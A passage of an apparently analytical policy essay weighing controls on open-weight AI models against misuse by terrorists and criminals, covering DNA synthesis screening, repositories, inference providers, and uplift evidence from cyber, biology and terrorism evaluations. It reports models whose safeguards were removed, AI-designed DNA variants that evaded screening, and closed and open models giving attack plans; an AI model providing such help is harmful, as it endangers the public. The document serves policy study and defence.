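There is more support for the narrower claim that many users would switch to Chinese models if the United States alone restricted its developers. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face over the previous year. People had also made more than 200,000 modified versions of the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. With substitutes so popular, switching would be easy. But Chinese developers won their 41 per cent share while American developers were free to publish, so it does not measure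 the effect of a restriction. The argument is also much weaker if a rule covers the main developers in both countries.

There may be little supervision of misuse to lose, because someone who runs an open model on a private computer is already unobserved. Displacement matters more for customers of large cloud companies, which can spot some abuse and might lose those customers to less careful competitors. Santana Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks from extreme capabilities. He favours combining openness with checks built into AI chips, so he only partly agrees with the people who signed the letter.

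### Attackers need only one gap

Giving everyone the same model may not help attackers and defenders equally. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 computer systems and a 99.9 per cent chance of repairing each one in time. If the repairs are independent, the chance that it repairs every system in time is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. With a 99 per cent chance for each system, that figure falls almost to zero. An attacker with a good model can search all 1,000 systems for any that the organisation missed.

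Kapoor and colleagues reply that an attacker who finds a gap may still fail to complete the attack. Well-run organisations protect themselves in layers, so an intruder who gets in still has to reach something valuable without setting off an alarm. If three independent barriers each stopped 90 per cent of attempts, only one in 1,000 would succeed. The true success rate is probably higher, because a model that helps an attacker past the first barrier may help with the others too.

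Defenders also know their own systems better than an intruder does, and a software company can search its code for flaws before selling it. A single patch protects every customer who installs it. Google's AI agent Big Sleep reportedly stopped attackers from exploiting a flaw in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But customers often install patches late, and until they do, an attacker can study the published patch to find the flaw and exploit it.

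Big Sleep also shows that useful defensive AI doesn't have to be open. Developers can give security teams early access to closed models, sometimes before any comparable open model exists. Open models can better serve organisations that no developer would think to invite, and those that cannot send confidential data outside. NTIA gives the example of SecurityBERT, a fine-tuned open model that detects cyberattacks while keeping data private.

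Defenders are in a much worse position in biology. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, whereas protecting a population could take years even with an emergency vaccine programme. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage and that AI may increase it. The main defences include screening orders for synthetic DNA, detecting outbreaks early and stockpiling medicines, none of which requires the public to have a model's weights. The claim that openness favours defenders is therefore more convincing for software than for disease.

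Stronger defences also need funding. Everyone benefits when a hospital or a DNA supplier becomes harder to exploit, so each organisation has a reason to spend too little. The UK's AI Security Institute has offered up to £4 million in grants for protecting society against AI risks, and the OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to a group of causes that includes such work. Yet there is little evidence about which measures work against AI-assisted attacks. The July letter's requests to policymakers cover computing power, shared datasets and evaluation tools, but not money to repair old systems or screen DNA orders. Anyone who relies on defence as the alternative to restriction should request that money too.

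### When small risks add up

Comparing each model only with the one before it can hide the cumulative risk that Tse and colleagues warn about. If every release adds 5 per cent to the existing risk, ten releases raise it by about 63 per cent (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), although no single release looks serious.

NTIA's approach is open to this objection. Under it, officials considering restrictions on future models would count only the risk beyond that of open models already in circulation, because restricting a new model does nothing about copies of older ones. NTIA also warned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to distribute another. Without a limit on total risk, however, all ten releases could pass its test.

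One remedy is to decide in advance how much total risk is tolerable, as the *International AI Safety Report* recommended in 2025. If the limit were 25 per cent above the starting level, the fourth release would bring the total to about 22 per cent and the fifth to 28 per cent. Reviewers would stop the fifth, even though it added no more than the others. But they would have to estimate the total risk to society, which is much harder than comparing two models.

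Supporters of openness can fairly reply that the calculation applies only to releases that give attackers something new. An attacker needs only one model, so ten equally capable ones do not raise the risk by 63 per cent.

They can also point out that defences improve between releases. If better defences cut the risk by 3 per cent after each release, ten releases would raise it by about 20 per cent instead of 63. A cut of about 4.8 per cent each time would cancel the increase. According to Tse and colleagues, the outcome depends on whether defenders adapt faster than open models improve and attackers obtain them.

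## The case for control at hosts, suppliers and machines

Some defences work because a company refuses a particular customer, as when a DNA supplier turns down a suspicious order. A third group of writers would base policy mainly on such refusals and extend them to repositories, companies that rent out servers, and drone manufacturers.

### Kreps's argument against bans

*Democratizing harm* (Kreps, 2021), a Brookings Institution report, made an early version of this argument about robots. It contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which take a great deal of money, natural resources and scientific expertise to build. The governments that have all of these want to stop others from building such weapons. Companies and universities develop most AI for civilian purposes, publish some of it, and make it cheaper over time.

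Armed groups were already using cheap commercial technology. Kreps cites a count of 440 armed drone attacks by non-state actors, all but seven of them in the Middle East and North Africa. In Mosul, the Islamic State group flew about 300 drone missions in one month, a third of them armed strikes, using small quadcopters that cost $650.

Kreps considers a ban on AI as a whole impossible because it would cover voice assistants and predictive typing. A ban on "unacceptable" uses would be narrower, but too vague to stop the technology spreading. Autonomous weapons are a more precise target. By 2021, 28 governments had proposed banning them, but the United States and Russia had blocked any binding agreement. Each country might gain if all of them abstained, but none wants to abstain alone. Violations would also be hard to prove. A United Nations report described a Turkish-made quadcopter, used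 in Libya in 2020, that could be flown manually or find targets by itself, but left it unclear whether the drone had ever attacked autonomously. Even a successful treaty would bind governments but not the armed groups that worry Kreps.

She therefore prefers partnerships between governments and manufacturers. A company could design a drone's hardware or software to keep it out of places such as military bases. This has an advantage over a ban because one manufacturer's decision affects every machine it sells, including those it unknowingly sells to terrorists. But it does little to stop people who build their own drones and load open flight-control software onto them.

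Kreps wrote a year before ChatGPT appeared and discussed language models mainly as tools for phishing and propaganda. Open-weight models have since come within months of the best closed ones, which strengthens her point that AI spreads too easily to ban. However, the American government showed in June 2026 that it could remove particular models from the market when one company held the only copies. More organisations also now operate between developers and users. Her reasoning extends to repositories and inference providers, which governments can find and fine much more easily than anonymous users.

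### Repositories

When someone uploads a model to Hugging Face, the site automatically scans the files for malicious code that could harm the computer of anyone who opens them. The scan does not assess what the model could help a person do. To judge that, the site relies on its content rules, the uploader's description and complaints from other people. Its staff can then restrict or remove the model.

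Uploaders can also gate a model, requiring users to log in and share their username and email address before downloading it. Some add a form asking who the user is and what they want the model for. The uploader can approve requests automatically or one at a time. Individual approval is feasible for a model meant for a few hundred researchers, but hardly for one meant for everybody. An email address also proves little about who the user is.

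Hugging Face hosts more than two million public models and could not examine them all. Even an hour on each would keep 1,000 reviewers busy for about a year. It could more easily concentrate on unusually capable models and on those whose safeguards someone has removed, which are fairly easy to find because uploaders often advertise the removal. Taking such models down would mostly affect casual users, because a determined person could look for the same file on another repository or a file-sharing network, or get it from an acquaintance.

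In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires hosting companies to let people report illegal content and to act on those reports. They must also alert the authorities if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life. The Act does not make them search everything they store, and a model that could help with a crime is not usually illegal in itself. The United States has no general law of this kind. In both places, therefore, hosting companies mostly follow their own rules when deciding what to do about models that are dangerous but lawful.

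### Inference providers and cloud companies

Companies that run models or rent out servers usually know more about their users than a repository does, because the users pay them. An inference provider receives every request and returns every answer, so it can filter both, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. A cloud company that rents out whole servers sees who is paying, how many chips they use and for how long, but usually not which model they are running.

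These checks are most useful for models as large as Kimi K3, which few people can run on their own hardware. The checks become less useful as smaller models approach the same capabilities.

Some counter-terrorism specialists want repositories, hosting platforms, and infrastructure and inference providers to have obligations alongside the developer. Inference providers would make proportionate checks on customers who run models without safeguards on a large scale. Limiting the checks to large-scale use is sensible, because it would spare a researcher who tries such a model briefly but still catch a criminal business that sells access to one.

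A provider would first have to know that a model's safeguards were missing. It can easily check the models in its own catalogue, but a customer may upload modified weights under a harmless name. The provider could ask each uploaded model a short set of harmful questions and see how often it refused. A cloud company renting out bare servers could not run this test without inspecting its customers' machines.

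Determined customers can give false names, buy through a reseller or divide their work among several companies so that none sees a large total. They can also look for a provider in a country with laxer rules, or buy their own chips.

Most of these checks are company policy. American sanctions forbid companies to serve listed terrorist groups, which gives companies a reason to check customers' names, but customers can evade the check by giving a false name. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained certain large models. The proposal would not have required identity checks on American customers or reports on customers who only ran a published model, which may be all that someone needs to do to misuse it.

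### DNA suppliers

DNA synthesis companies make strands of genetic material to order, mostly for medical and industrial research. A language model can supply information about a pathogen, but someone who wants to make the pathogen also needs physical material, and may have to buy it from one of these companies.

The concern is more than twenty years old. In 2002 scientists in New York State announced that they had made an infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* puts the price of synthetic DNA at that time at more than $10 per nucleotide, or letter of genetic code, and reports that it has since fallen more than a thousandfold. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* ordered a small fragment of smallpox DNA for delivery to a house in London (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, *The evolution of the United States nucleic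 acid screening policies*, 2026). In 2009 five companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen their orders.

A supplier's software compares each order with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, staff investigate the customer, for instance by confirming that they work at a laboratory that studies the disease. The supplier can refuse the order and report it. Suppliers need to check both the sequence and the customer because vaccine researchers often have good reasons to order dangerous sequences, and the sequence alone does not show who is ordering it or why.

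Until recently, American suppliers screened orders mostly by choice. President Trump withdrew an earlier requirement in May 2025, days after it was due to take effect, and the White House issued a replacement, NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026. According to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), NSTM-6 will require anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, using software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check customers' identities, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

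NSTM-6 also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. They must run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

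The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. NTI points out that suppliers who serve only these customers have little reason to pay for screening. The policy therefore applies mainly to scientists whom universities and funding agencies already supervise, and leaves out many buyers whom nobody supervises.

In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) reports other concerns from biosecurity researchers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy applies to new synthesisers but not to the many already in use, and that people can alter DNA without making it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford University sees the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress, but doubts that NIST will get enough money for the work.

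Two bills in Congress would go further, and NTI wants legislators to combine them into a law covering every supplier. A summary from the advocacy group ARI (2026) describes a bill that would require audits, civil penalties and a way to detect dangerous orders split among suppliers. Several large American synthesis companies support a rule for the whole market because those that screen now compete with others that save money by not screening. Life scientists, security experts and former White House officials also called for mandatory screening in GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

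No binding standard applies worldwide, so the checks on an order can depend more on the supplier and country than on the danger, as *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* observes. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, compare several countries' rules. With NSTM-6 added, the position in late 2026 is roughly as follows:

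| Place | Screening rules | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Compulsory for purchases by recipients of federal life sciences funding, phased in by October 2027 | Loss of funding and penalties for fraud |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance since October 2024 | No comparable penalties |
| European Union | Proposed law covering all suppliers, with adoption expected in 2027 | Audits and fines of up to 5 per cent of global revenue, if adopted |
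| New Zealand | Proposed law, stalled over unrelated provisions | None yet |
| China | No national policy, but some large suppliers follow the industry consortium's standards | None specific to screening |

American law can influence suppliers in other countries. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers buy 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA. They think a rule requiring every supplier to screen in order to sell to these customers could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. NSTM-6 covers only some American customers, so it will probably achieve less.

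### How well DNA screening works

NIST tested several screening programs by sending their developers a set of sequences without revealing which ones it considered dangerous. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* reports that every program flagged more than 95 per cent of the dangerous sequences and correctly classified more than 97 per cent of all the sequences. Most disagreements involved a single program and came from differences in method or in the definition of a dangerous sequence. The test covered the basic task of recognising sequences identified in current recommendations, so it provides little evidence about how well the programs detect deliberate attempts at evasion.

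Screening software did worse when researchers used AI to disguise the sequences. A team that included scientists from Microsoft and several DNA companies used protein-design programs to produce more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. The team reported in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) that thousands of the variants escaped detection. It then helped develop a patch, after which the software missed about 3 per cent. The researchers worked entirely on computers, so they did not establish how many of the variants would have been harmful.

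In an earlier experiment, in 2024, Edison, Toner and Esvelt tested the whole buying process by asking 38 companies for disguised DNA from which a scientist could reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus. Thirty-six were willing to supply it, including 12 members of the industry consortium. Epstein and colleagues also report that the consortium called the test misleading. It said the companies knew the orders came from well-known laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and that its members had screened both the sequences and the customers correctly.

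That reply is reasonable about strangers, since a buyer without such credentials might have been refused. It is less reassuring about insiders, because Zhang's hypothetical radicalised microbiologist has access to a university laboratory and might look as trustworthy as the researchers did.

The good results for software are compatible with the poor results for companies. NIST tested only whether the programs recognised undisguised sequences, whereas the companies received disguised orders from a respected institution. Kane and Parker interviewed 18 companies in 2024 and attributed differences in how sensitive their screening was, and how closely they checked its performance, to a lack of standardised oversight. NSTM-6 addresses this partly by having NIST test suppliers as well as their software.

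These results do not apply directly to AI companies. A DNA supplier can compare orders with a list of known pathogens, but no similar list exists for requests to a language model, because many dangerous requests also have lawful uses. A supplier can also refuse each new order, while a repository can refuse only before the first download, because the user then has a permanent copy.

### Privacy, cost and machines at home

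Checks can expose confidential information. A DNA order may reveal what drug a company is developing, and a hospital's requests to a language model may reveal its patients' illnesses. One early screening program avoided part of the problem by checking orders without sending them to an outside database, and researchers have since developed more advanced privacy-preserving systems. Inference providers find privacy harder to protect because they usually have to process the requests themselves, and automated monitoring uses that data for a further purpose. Checking the identity of unusually heavy users intrudes less than examining everyone's requests, but it will miss more misuse.

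Lawful customers may also pay more or wait longer. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a cost of £0.95 per order for checking whether a customer has a legitimate purpose when the order is longer than 200 base pairs. According to *Closing the implementation gap*, the non-profit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science gives away screening software, so small suppliers do not have to write their own.

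False alarms add to the cost of screening. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a supplier receives 100,000 harmless orders and its software wrongly flags 2 per cent of them. If investigating each of those 2,000 orders cost £20, the total would be £40,000, or 40p per order received. That is not much for a long gene, but it could be significant for a short, cheap strand. Epstein and colleagues report that screening has become a larger share of suppliers' costs as DNA has become cheaper. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large companies can afford compliance more easily, so badly designed rules could protect them from smaller competitors.

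Some biosecurity researchers doubt that screening is worth even a modest cost. They consider it largely performative because institutions already oversee the laboratories that use synthetic DNA. This may be true of a well-run university department, but it does not address the concern about someone who orders from a private address.

Privately owned machines are harder to control. Someone who has a copy of a model and enough chips does not need an inference provider, and someone with an old benchtop synthesiser may not need a DNA supplier. NSTM-6 encourages manufacturers to buy back older synthesisers or accept them in part exchange, but does not require them to.

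Supporters of these controls reply that the controls can help without reaching everyone. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out goals for 2030 for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of companies selling synthetic DNA or benchtop devices to screen orders and customers, and 90 per cent of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants legitimate customers to still be able to buy genetic material cheaply and easily.

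If 80 per cent of suppliers screened orders and each of those had a 90 per cent chance of stopping a dangerous one, someone who picked a supplier at random would succeed 28 per cent of the time. If the plan required orders from three different suppliers, and the outcomes were independent, the chance of all three going undetected would be about 2 per cent. But a buyer who knew which suppliers did not screen could go straight to them. Monrad and colleagues therefore want policies and disclosures to leave attackers uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through. Certification makes this uncertainty harder to maintain, because researchers have to know which suppliers are certified. A rule that covered every supplier would reduce the need for secrecy.

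Failed attempts can also help investigators. The patched software misses 3 per cent of disguised sequences, so someone who submitted them at random would trigger about 32 alerts for every one that passed. Under the old voluntary arrangements, a supplier might have refused such an order and told nobody. NSTM-6 requires reports to federal authorities, who could notice the same person trying several companies. When an inference provider closes an account, the payment details and usage records may also help the police, but only if the provider keeps them.

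The benefits of these controls depend on the attacker. A refused order or a closed account may lead a lone individual or a small gang to give up or get caught. A group that holds territory can buy equipment through intermediaries and operate it privately, so checks on its purchases of chips, synthesisers and drone parts would matter more than checks on its online accounts.

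## How much open models add to what non-state actors can do

Whether any of these controls is worth imposing depends on uplift, meaning how much a model adds to a person's ability to do something, compared with other available means such as web search. Researchers test what a model can do, record whether it answers harmful requests, and collect cases in which people have used one to cause harm. These kinds of evidence are easy to confuse. A model that can break into a network may refuse to do so, one that answers a question about explosives may get the chemistry wrong, and a plotter who asks a chatbot for advice may learn nothing he could not have found in a library.

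Users of an open model can run a version that does not refuse harmful requests, so the model's abilities and the record of what attackers have done with it matter more than whether the original version refuses.

### How often models answer terrorists' questions

Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit that works with governments and technology companies, published the first results of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark in July 2026. Its director describes the pilot in Hadley (2026), *Guardrails Under Test*. The team listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism, tested 26 of them on 27 models (23 open), and graded nearly 2,500 responses. They presented each request three ways, with a user who wanted to cause harm, one who gave no particular purpose, and one who claimed to be a researcher.

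To measure uplift, *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* compared the models' responses with what a competent person could find in a similar time, using software to run the equivalent web searches. A response counted as uplift only if it went beyond what the software found, and 32 per cent did. The models refused outright in 57 per cent of cases. In another 15 per cent, they warned that the request was dangerous and then answered it anyway.

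Changing the stated purpose of the requests from harm to research raised compliance from 17 to 42 per cent, although the technical content stayed the same. The higher figure is probably the better guide to what a real attacker would encounter, since few would admit to a harmful purpose.

According to Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), the models refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and acquiring firearms. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public information, and nine of those models gave technically accurate, usable instructions.

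Whether a model was open or closed did not predict its rank. The two safest were Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Abu Dhabi's Falcon3, which is open. But the pilot included only four closed models, too few for a firm comparison. It also included two open models whose safeguards other people had removed, and these complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. If every model received the same number of requests, those two account for at most 7 points of the 32 per cent, so the other 25 models gave real assistance at least 27 per cent of the time.

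The pilot has other limits. The team made each request only once, and only in English text. Hadley regards every figure as a lower bound because an ordinary user would try again after a refusal. That is reasonable about refusals, but models might do better or worse on the 126 kinds of misuse that the team did not test. The ranking of individual models is also shaky, because 2,500 responses is little more than one for each combination of 27 models, 26 kinds of misuse and three stated purposes. The graders judged written answers without watching anyone try to use them.

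CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reports a larger test in October, in which Tech Against Terrorism put hundreds of requests to more than 130 models and three in five failed. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even one complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject. This is a sensible standard for a developer, because one answer may be enough for an attacker, but it makes the failure rate a poor measure of how often models help. For example, a model with a 0.5 per cent chance of answering each of 200 such requests would fail about 63 per cent of the time.

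Closed models can also give people harmful help. According to *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all given its investigators viable plans for terrorist attacks. If closed models answer such requests, an open model adds less to what non-state actors can do than its own compliance rate suggests. The main remaining difference is that a closed model's provider may intervene.

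### What attackers have done

By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism had recorded more than 30 public cases in which people used AI as an operational assistant in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The cases involved at least 11 tools, and the organisation links them to more than 70 deaths. AI did not necessarily cause those deaths, since some of the attackers would surely have gone ahead without it.

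Neither Hadley's article nor the organisation's press release divides the cases between open and closed models, so the totals are not evidence about open models in particular. Other organisations describe individual cases, and the tool they name is usually ChatGPT. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 used ChatGPT to find guidance on explosives and evading the police. The family of a child wounded in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026 is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the attacker. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1625*, French investigators allege that a man used ChatGPT to research bombs for an attack in Paris, which he denies planning.

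These cases show that closed services do not keep attackers out. They probably also understate the role of open models, because the provider of a closed model may keep conversations that investigators can obtain. Someone who runs an open model on their own equipment leaves evidence only there, and may delete it. Nobody can tell from the published cases how large this bias is.

Organised groups also use AI. In summer 2025 and early 2026, Juelich interviewed former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group that began in north-eastern Nigeria. They told her the group had started using AI years earlier, and she describes AI as part of its combat and daily operations. These uses go well beyond propaganda, previously the best-documented use. But former members can more easily describe what the group did with AI than estimate which attacks would have failed without it.

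### Cyberattacks

The evidence that open models help attackers is stronger for hacking than for physical attacks, partly because evaluators can let a model attempt a whole attack on a test network. In July 2026, the British and American governments' AI institutes tested Kimi K3 through Moonshot's hosted service, a few days before Moonshot released the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes an attack on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

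K3 reached step 17 of the attack on average. GLM-5.2, the strongest open model for cyberattacks a month earlier, averaged step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had completed it six and seven times out of ten.

In another test, the evaluators measured how far each model could get towards exploiting 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any program on the target, while the best models reached it for an average of 20 flaws. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a similar pattern, in which K3 could sustain a long attack much better than earlier open models but produced no verified solutions on the hardest set of problems.

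The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards to measure what the models could do, but the public cannot use them in that state. K3 attempted every attack even with its safeguards on. For a criminal choosing between K3 and an ordinary account with an American company, K3's disadvantage would therefore be smaller than the scores imply.

The simulated network, however, was an easy target. It was deliberately built with a route for the attacker, had no defenders, and imposed no penalty for setting off alarms. The models also started with access to the network. The evaluators concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems without human help once someone had got it inside. Many small businesses and probably some hospitals have systems like these, but few banks do.

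Test scores may also underestimate a model because attackers can pair it with a harness, software that connects it to hacking tools and keeps it on task. Booz Allen, an American defence contractor, ranked 18 models for cyberattack ability, and Claude Sonnet 5 came fifteenth with a score of 13. With a harness, it rivalled Anthropic's stronger Mythos model, closing a 67-point gap, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Booz Allen has not tested open-weight or Chinese models with the best harnesses, but believes fully capable combinations already exist.

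Open models can also cost less to use. AISI calculated that one long attempt on the same simulated network cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The DeepSeek model did not get as far, but it would allow about 71 attempts for the price of one with a closed model. Criminals who try thousands of poorly protected targets may prefer the cheaper model.

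The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers using harnesses originally written for security testing. The NCSC said AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, largely because these harnesses were widely available, along with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell unauthorised access to models, which may be closed.

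The NCSC added that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that the tools gave them no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker. Three weeks earlier, its chief executive, Richard Horne, had warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) notes that software companies were finding many more flaws, though experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

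The NCSC's account is the best evidence so far that criminals benefit from open models in practice. It does not show how much of the increase open models caused, because some attackers used resellers of closed models instead, and others might switch to resellers if open models disappeared. In that case, the size of the effect would depend on how much resellers charge and how quickly the providers of closed models cut off the resellers' access.

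The July tests are also becoming outdated. Moonshot has since released K3's successor, and in December the NCSC published a warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). If open models keep trailing closed ones by three to eight months, attackers could have the abilities of today's newest closed models by summer 2027.

### Biology

Biological uplift is harder to measure because someone who understands a set of instructions may still fail to carry them out in a lab. The best evidence comes from controlled trials, in which researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI and compare the results.

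Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a laboratory trial from June to August 2025. They gave 153 novices practical tasks that together resemble the workflow for producing a virus. One group could use language models, while the other had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the workflow, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent).

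The group with models did better on four of the five separate tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. In growing cells, for example, 69 per cent succeeded, against 55 per cent of the other group. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean the models slightly hindered people, to 2.62 times.

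A trial of this size can rule out a very large effect, but it could miss a smaller one that would still be worrying. Suppose 6 per cent of novices succeed without AI and 12 per cent with it. Researchers would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that doubling by the usual statistical standard. The participants also worked in an equipped laboratory, so the trial did not test whether AI helps people obtain materials or avoid attention. Results for novices also do not carry over to a trained microbiologist, who might need help with only one difficult step.

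Models helped novices much more with written problems than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by a team that included researchers from Scale AI and SecureBio, compared novices with and without language models on eight sets of biology problems relevant to security. Those with models were about four times as accurate. The contrast with the laboratory trial suggests that practical skill was still an obstacle in 2025, even when a model supplied most of the knowledge.

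There is little direct evidence of how much open models add. In an early hackathon, participants used a version of Meta's open model Llama 2 with its safeguards removed to plan how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The model helped even though the participants, who were playing malicious actors, stated their aims openly. The exercise showed that the altered model would comply, but it didn't measure how much the model added because no comparison group used web search alone. OpenAI and Thinking Machines compared their own altered models mainly with existing models.

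The laboratory trial is out of date as a guide to open models. If open models trail closed ones by three to eight months, the best open models of December 2026 should be roughly as capable as closed models from April to September, which are at least several months newer than any model the participants used. Repeating the trial with newer models could show a larger effect, or it could show that a lack of hands-on skill still holds novices back.

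### The case that the danger is exaggerated

Some terrorism researchers think laboratory findings and hypothetical plots receive too much attention. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, 2026) starts from how terrorists have used other technologies. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA timed bombs with a Swiss gadget that reminded motorists when their parking would expire. The gadget was cheap and reliable, and using it required no expertise in advanced electronics.

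Glazzard and colleagues combine two earlier lists of what makes a technology attractive to violent groups. They ask what the technology can do, how easily terrorists can obtain and use it, and what it achieves. Language models are readily available, and they speed up propaganda, translation and research on targets. But terrorists could already do these things, and Glazzard and colleagues found little evidence that AI gives them new abilities in an attack.

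Skeptics are especially doubtful that open models help non-state actors with chemical, biological and radiological weapons, which still require skill to make and use. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in such weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s but never demonstrated a serious ability to use them. No one has confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation, despite many years of warnings. Over the same period, terrorists killed people with knives and vehicles, and used social media to broadcast their attacks.

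Exaggerating the threat diverts money and attention from other counter-terrorism work, and the fear it creates can lead to bad decisions. Glazzard and colleagues give the example of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which governments justified partly by citing the danger that terrorists would acquire weapons of mass destruction.

Hadley agrees with nearly all of their reasoning but draws the opposite conclusion about open models. He argues that if terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, simple, adaptable and hard to detect, a powerful model without safeguards on a private computer is close to ideal. He also thinks it is a mistake to look for one decisive piece of information, because a model can help an isolated person gradually over a long conversation by correcting mistakes, answering doubts and encouraging the plan.

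His reply is convincing about secrecy but less so about cost and effect. He acknowledges that Kimi K3 is too large for a home computer. Models that fit on one are less capable, though they might still help someone choose a target or avoid detection. But the parking timer was useful because it reliably set off bombs, and a tool that is only easy to obtain and conceal may not make its user much more dangerous.

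His argument about gradual help is stronger, and it is compatible with much of the sceptical case. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that the overall effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". The terrorism researchers Broekaert and Clarke, who reject both panic and complacency, point out that tools that make planning easier are particularly useful to decentralised groups and to people who act in a group's name without its direct support. Many small improvements could add up to more attacks without producing any new kind of attack.

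The Boko Haram interviews weaken the claim that serious use is mostly hypothetical, at least for groups that hold or contest territory, but they don't overturn the point about weapons of mass destruction. Glazzard and colleagues accept that hostile states and organised criminals may pose much greater AI-related risks than terrorists do, so their argument is consistent with the NCSC's findings and is a poor reason to dismiss concern about cybercrime.

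### The Belfer Center's predictions

Nobody has yet publicly confirmed a terrorist attack on the scale that worries supporters of early control. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) at Harvard's Belfer Center study how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a first cyber, biological or chemical attack of this kind. They outline two hypothetical scenarios and make nine predictions that events could prove wrong.

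A major event here means one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. In Pazzanese's (2026) interview, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Casper explained that some laws on advanced AI use similar thresholds. The cases in Tech Against Terrorism's tracker average a little over two deaths each, so most fall far short.

The most relevant prediction is that such an attack will probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards. Grouping the two makes the prediction less informative about open models. It is also hard to disprove, because only an attack with a well-protected closed model would contradict it, and after a disaster many people would doubt that the model had been well protected. A forecast of the chance that attackers will use an open model would be more useful for deciding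 what to do about open weights.

If poorly protected closed models are a plausible source of the first major attack, governments that restricted only open weights would leave much of the danger in place. The Government Accountability Office's results also support this conclusion.

### Evidence that would settle the question

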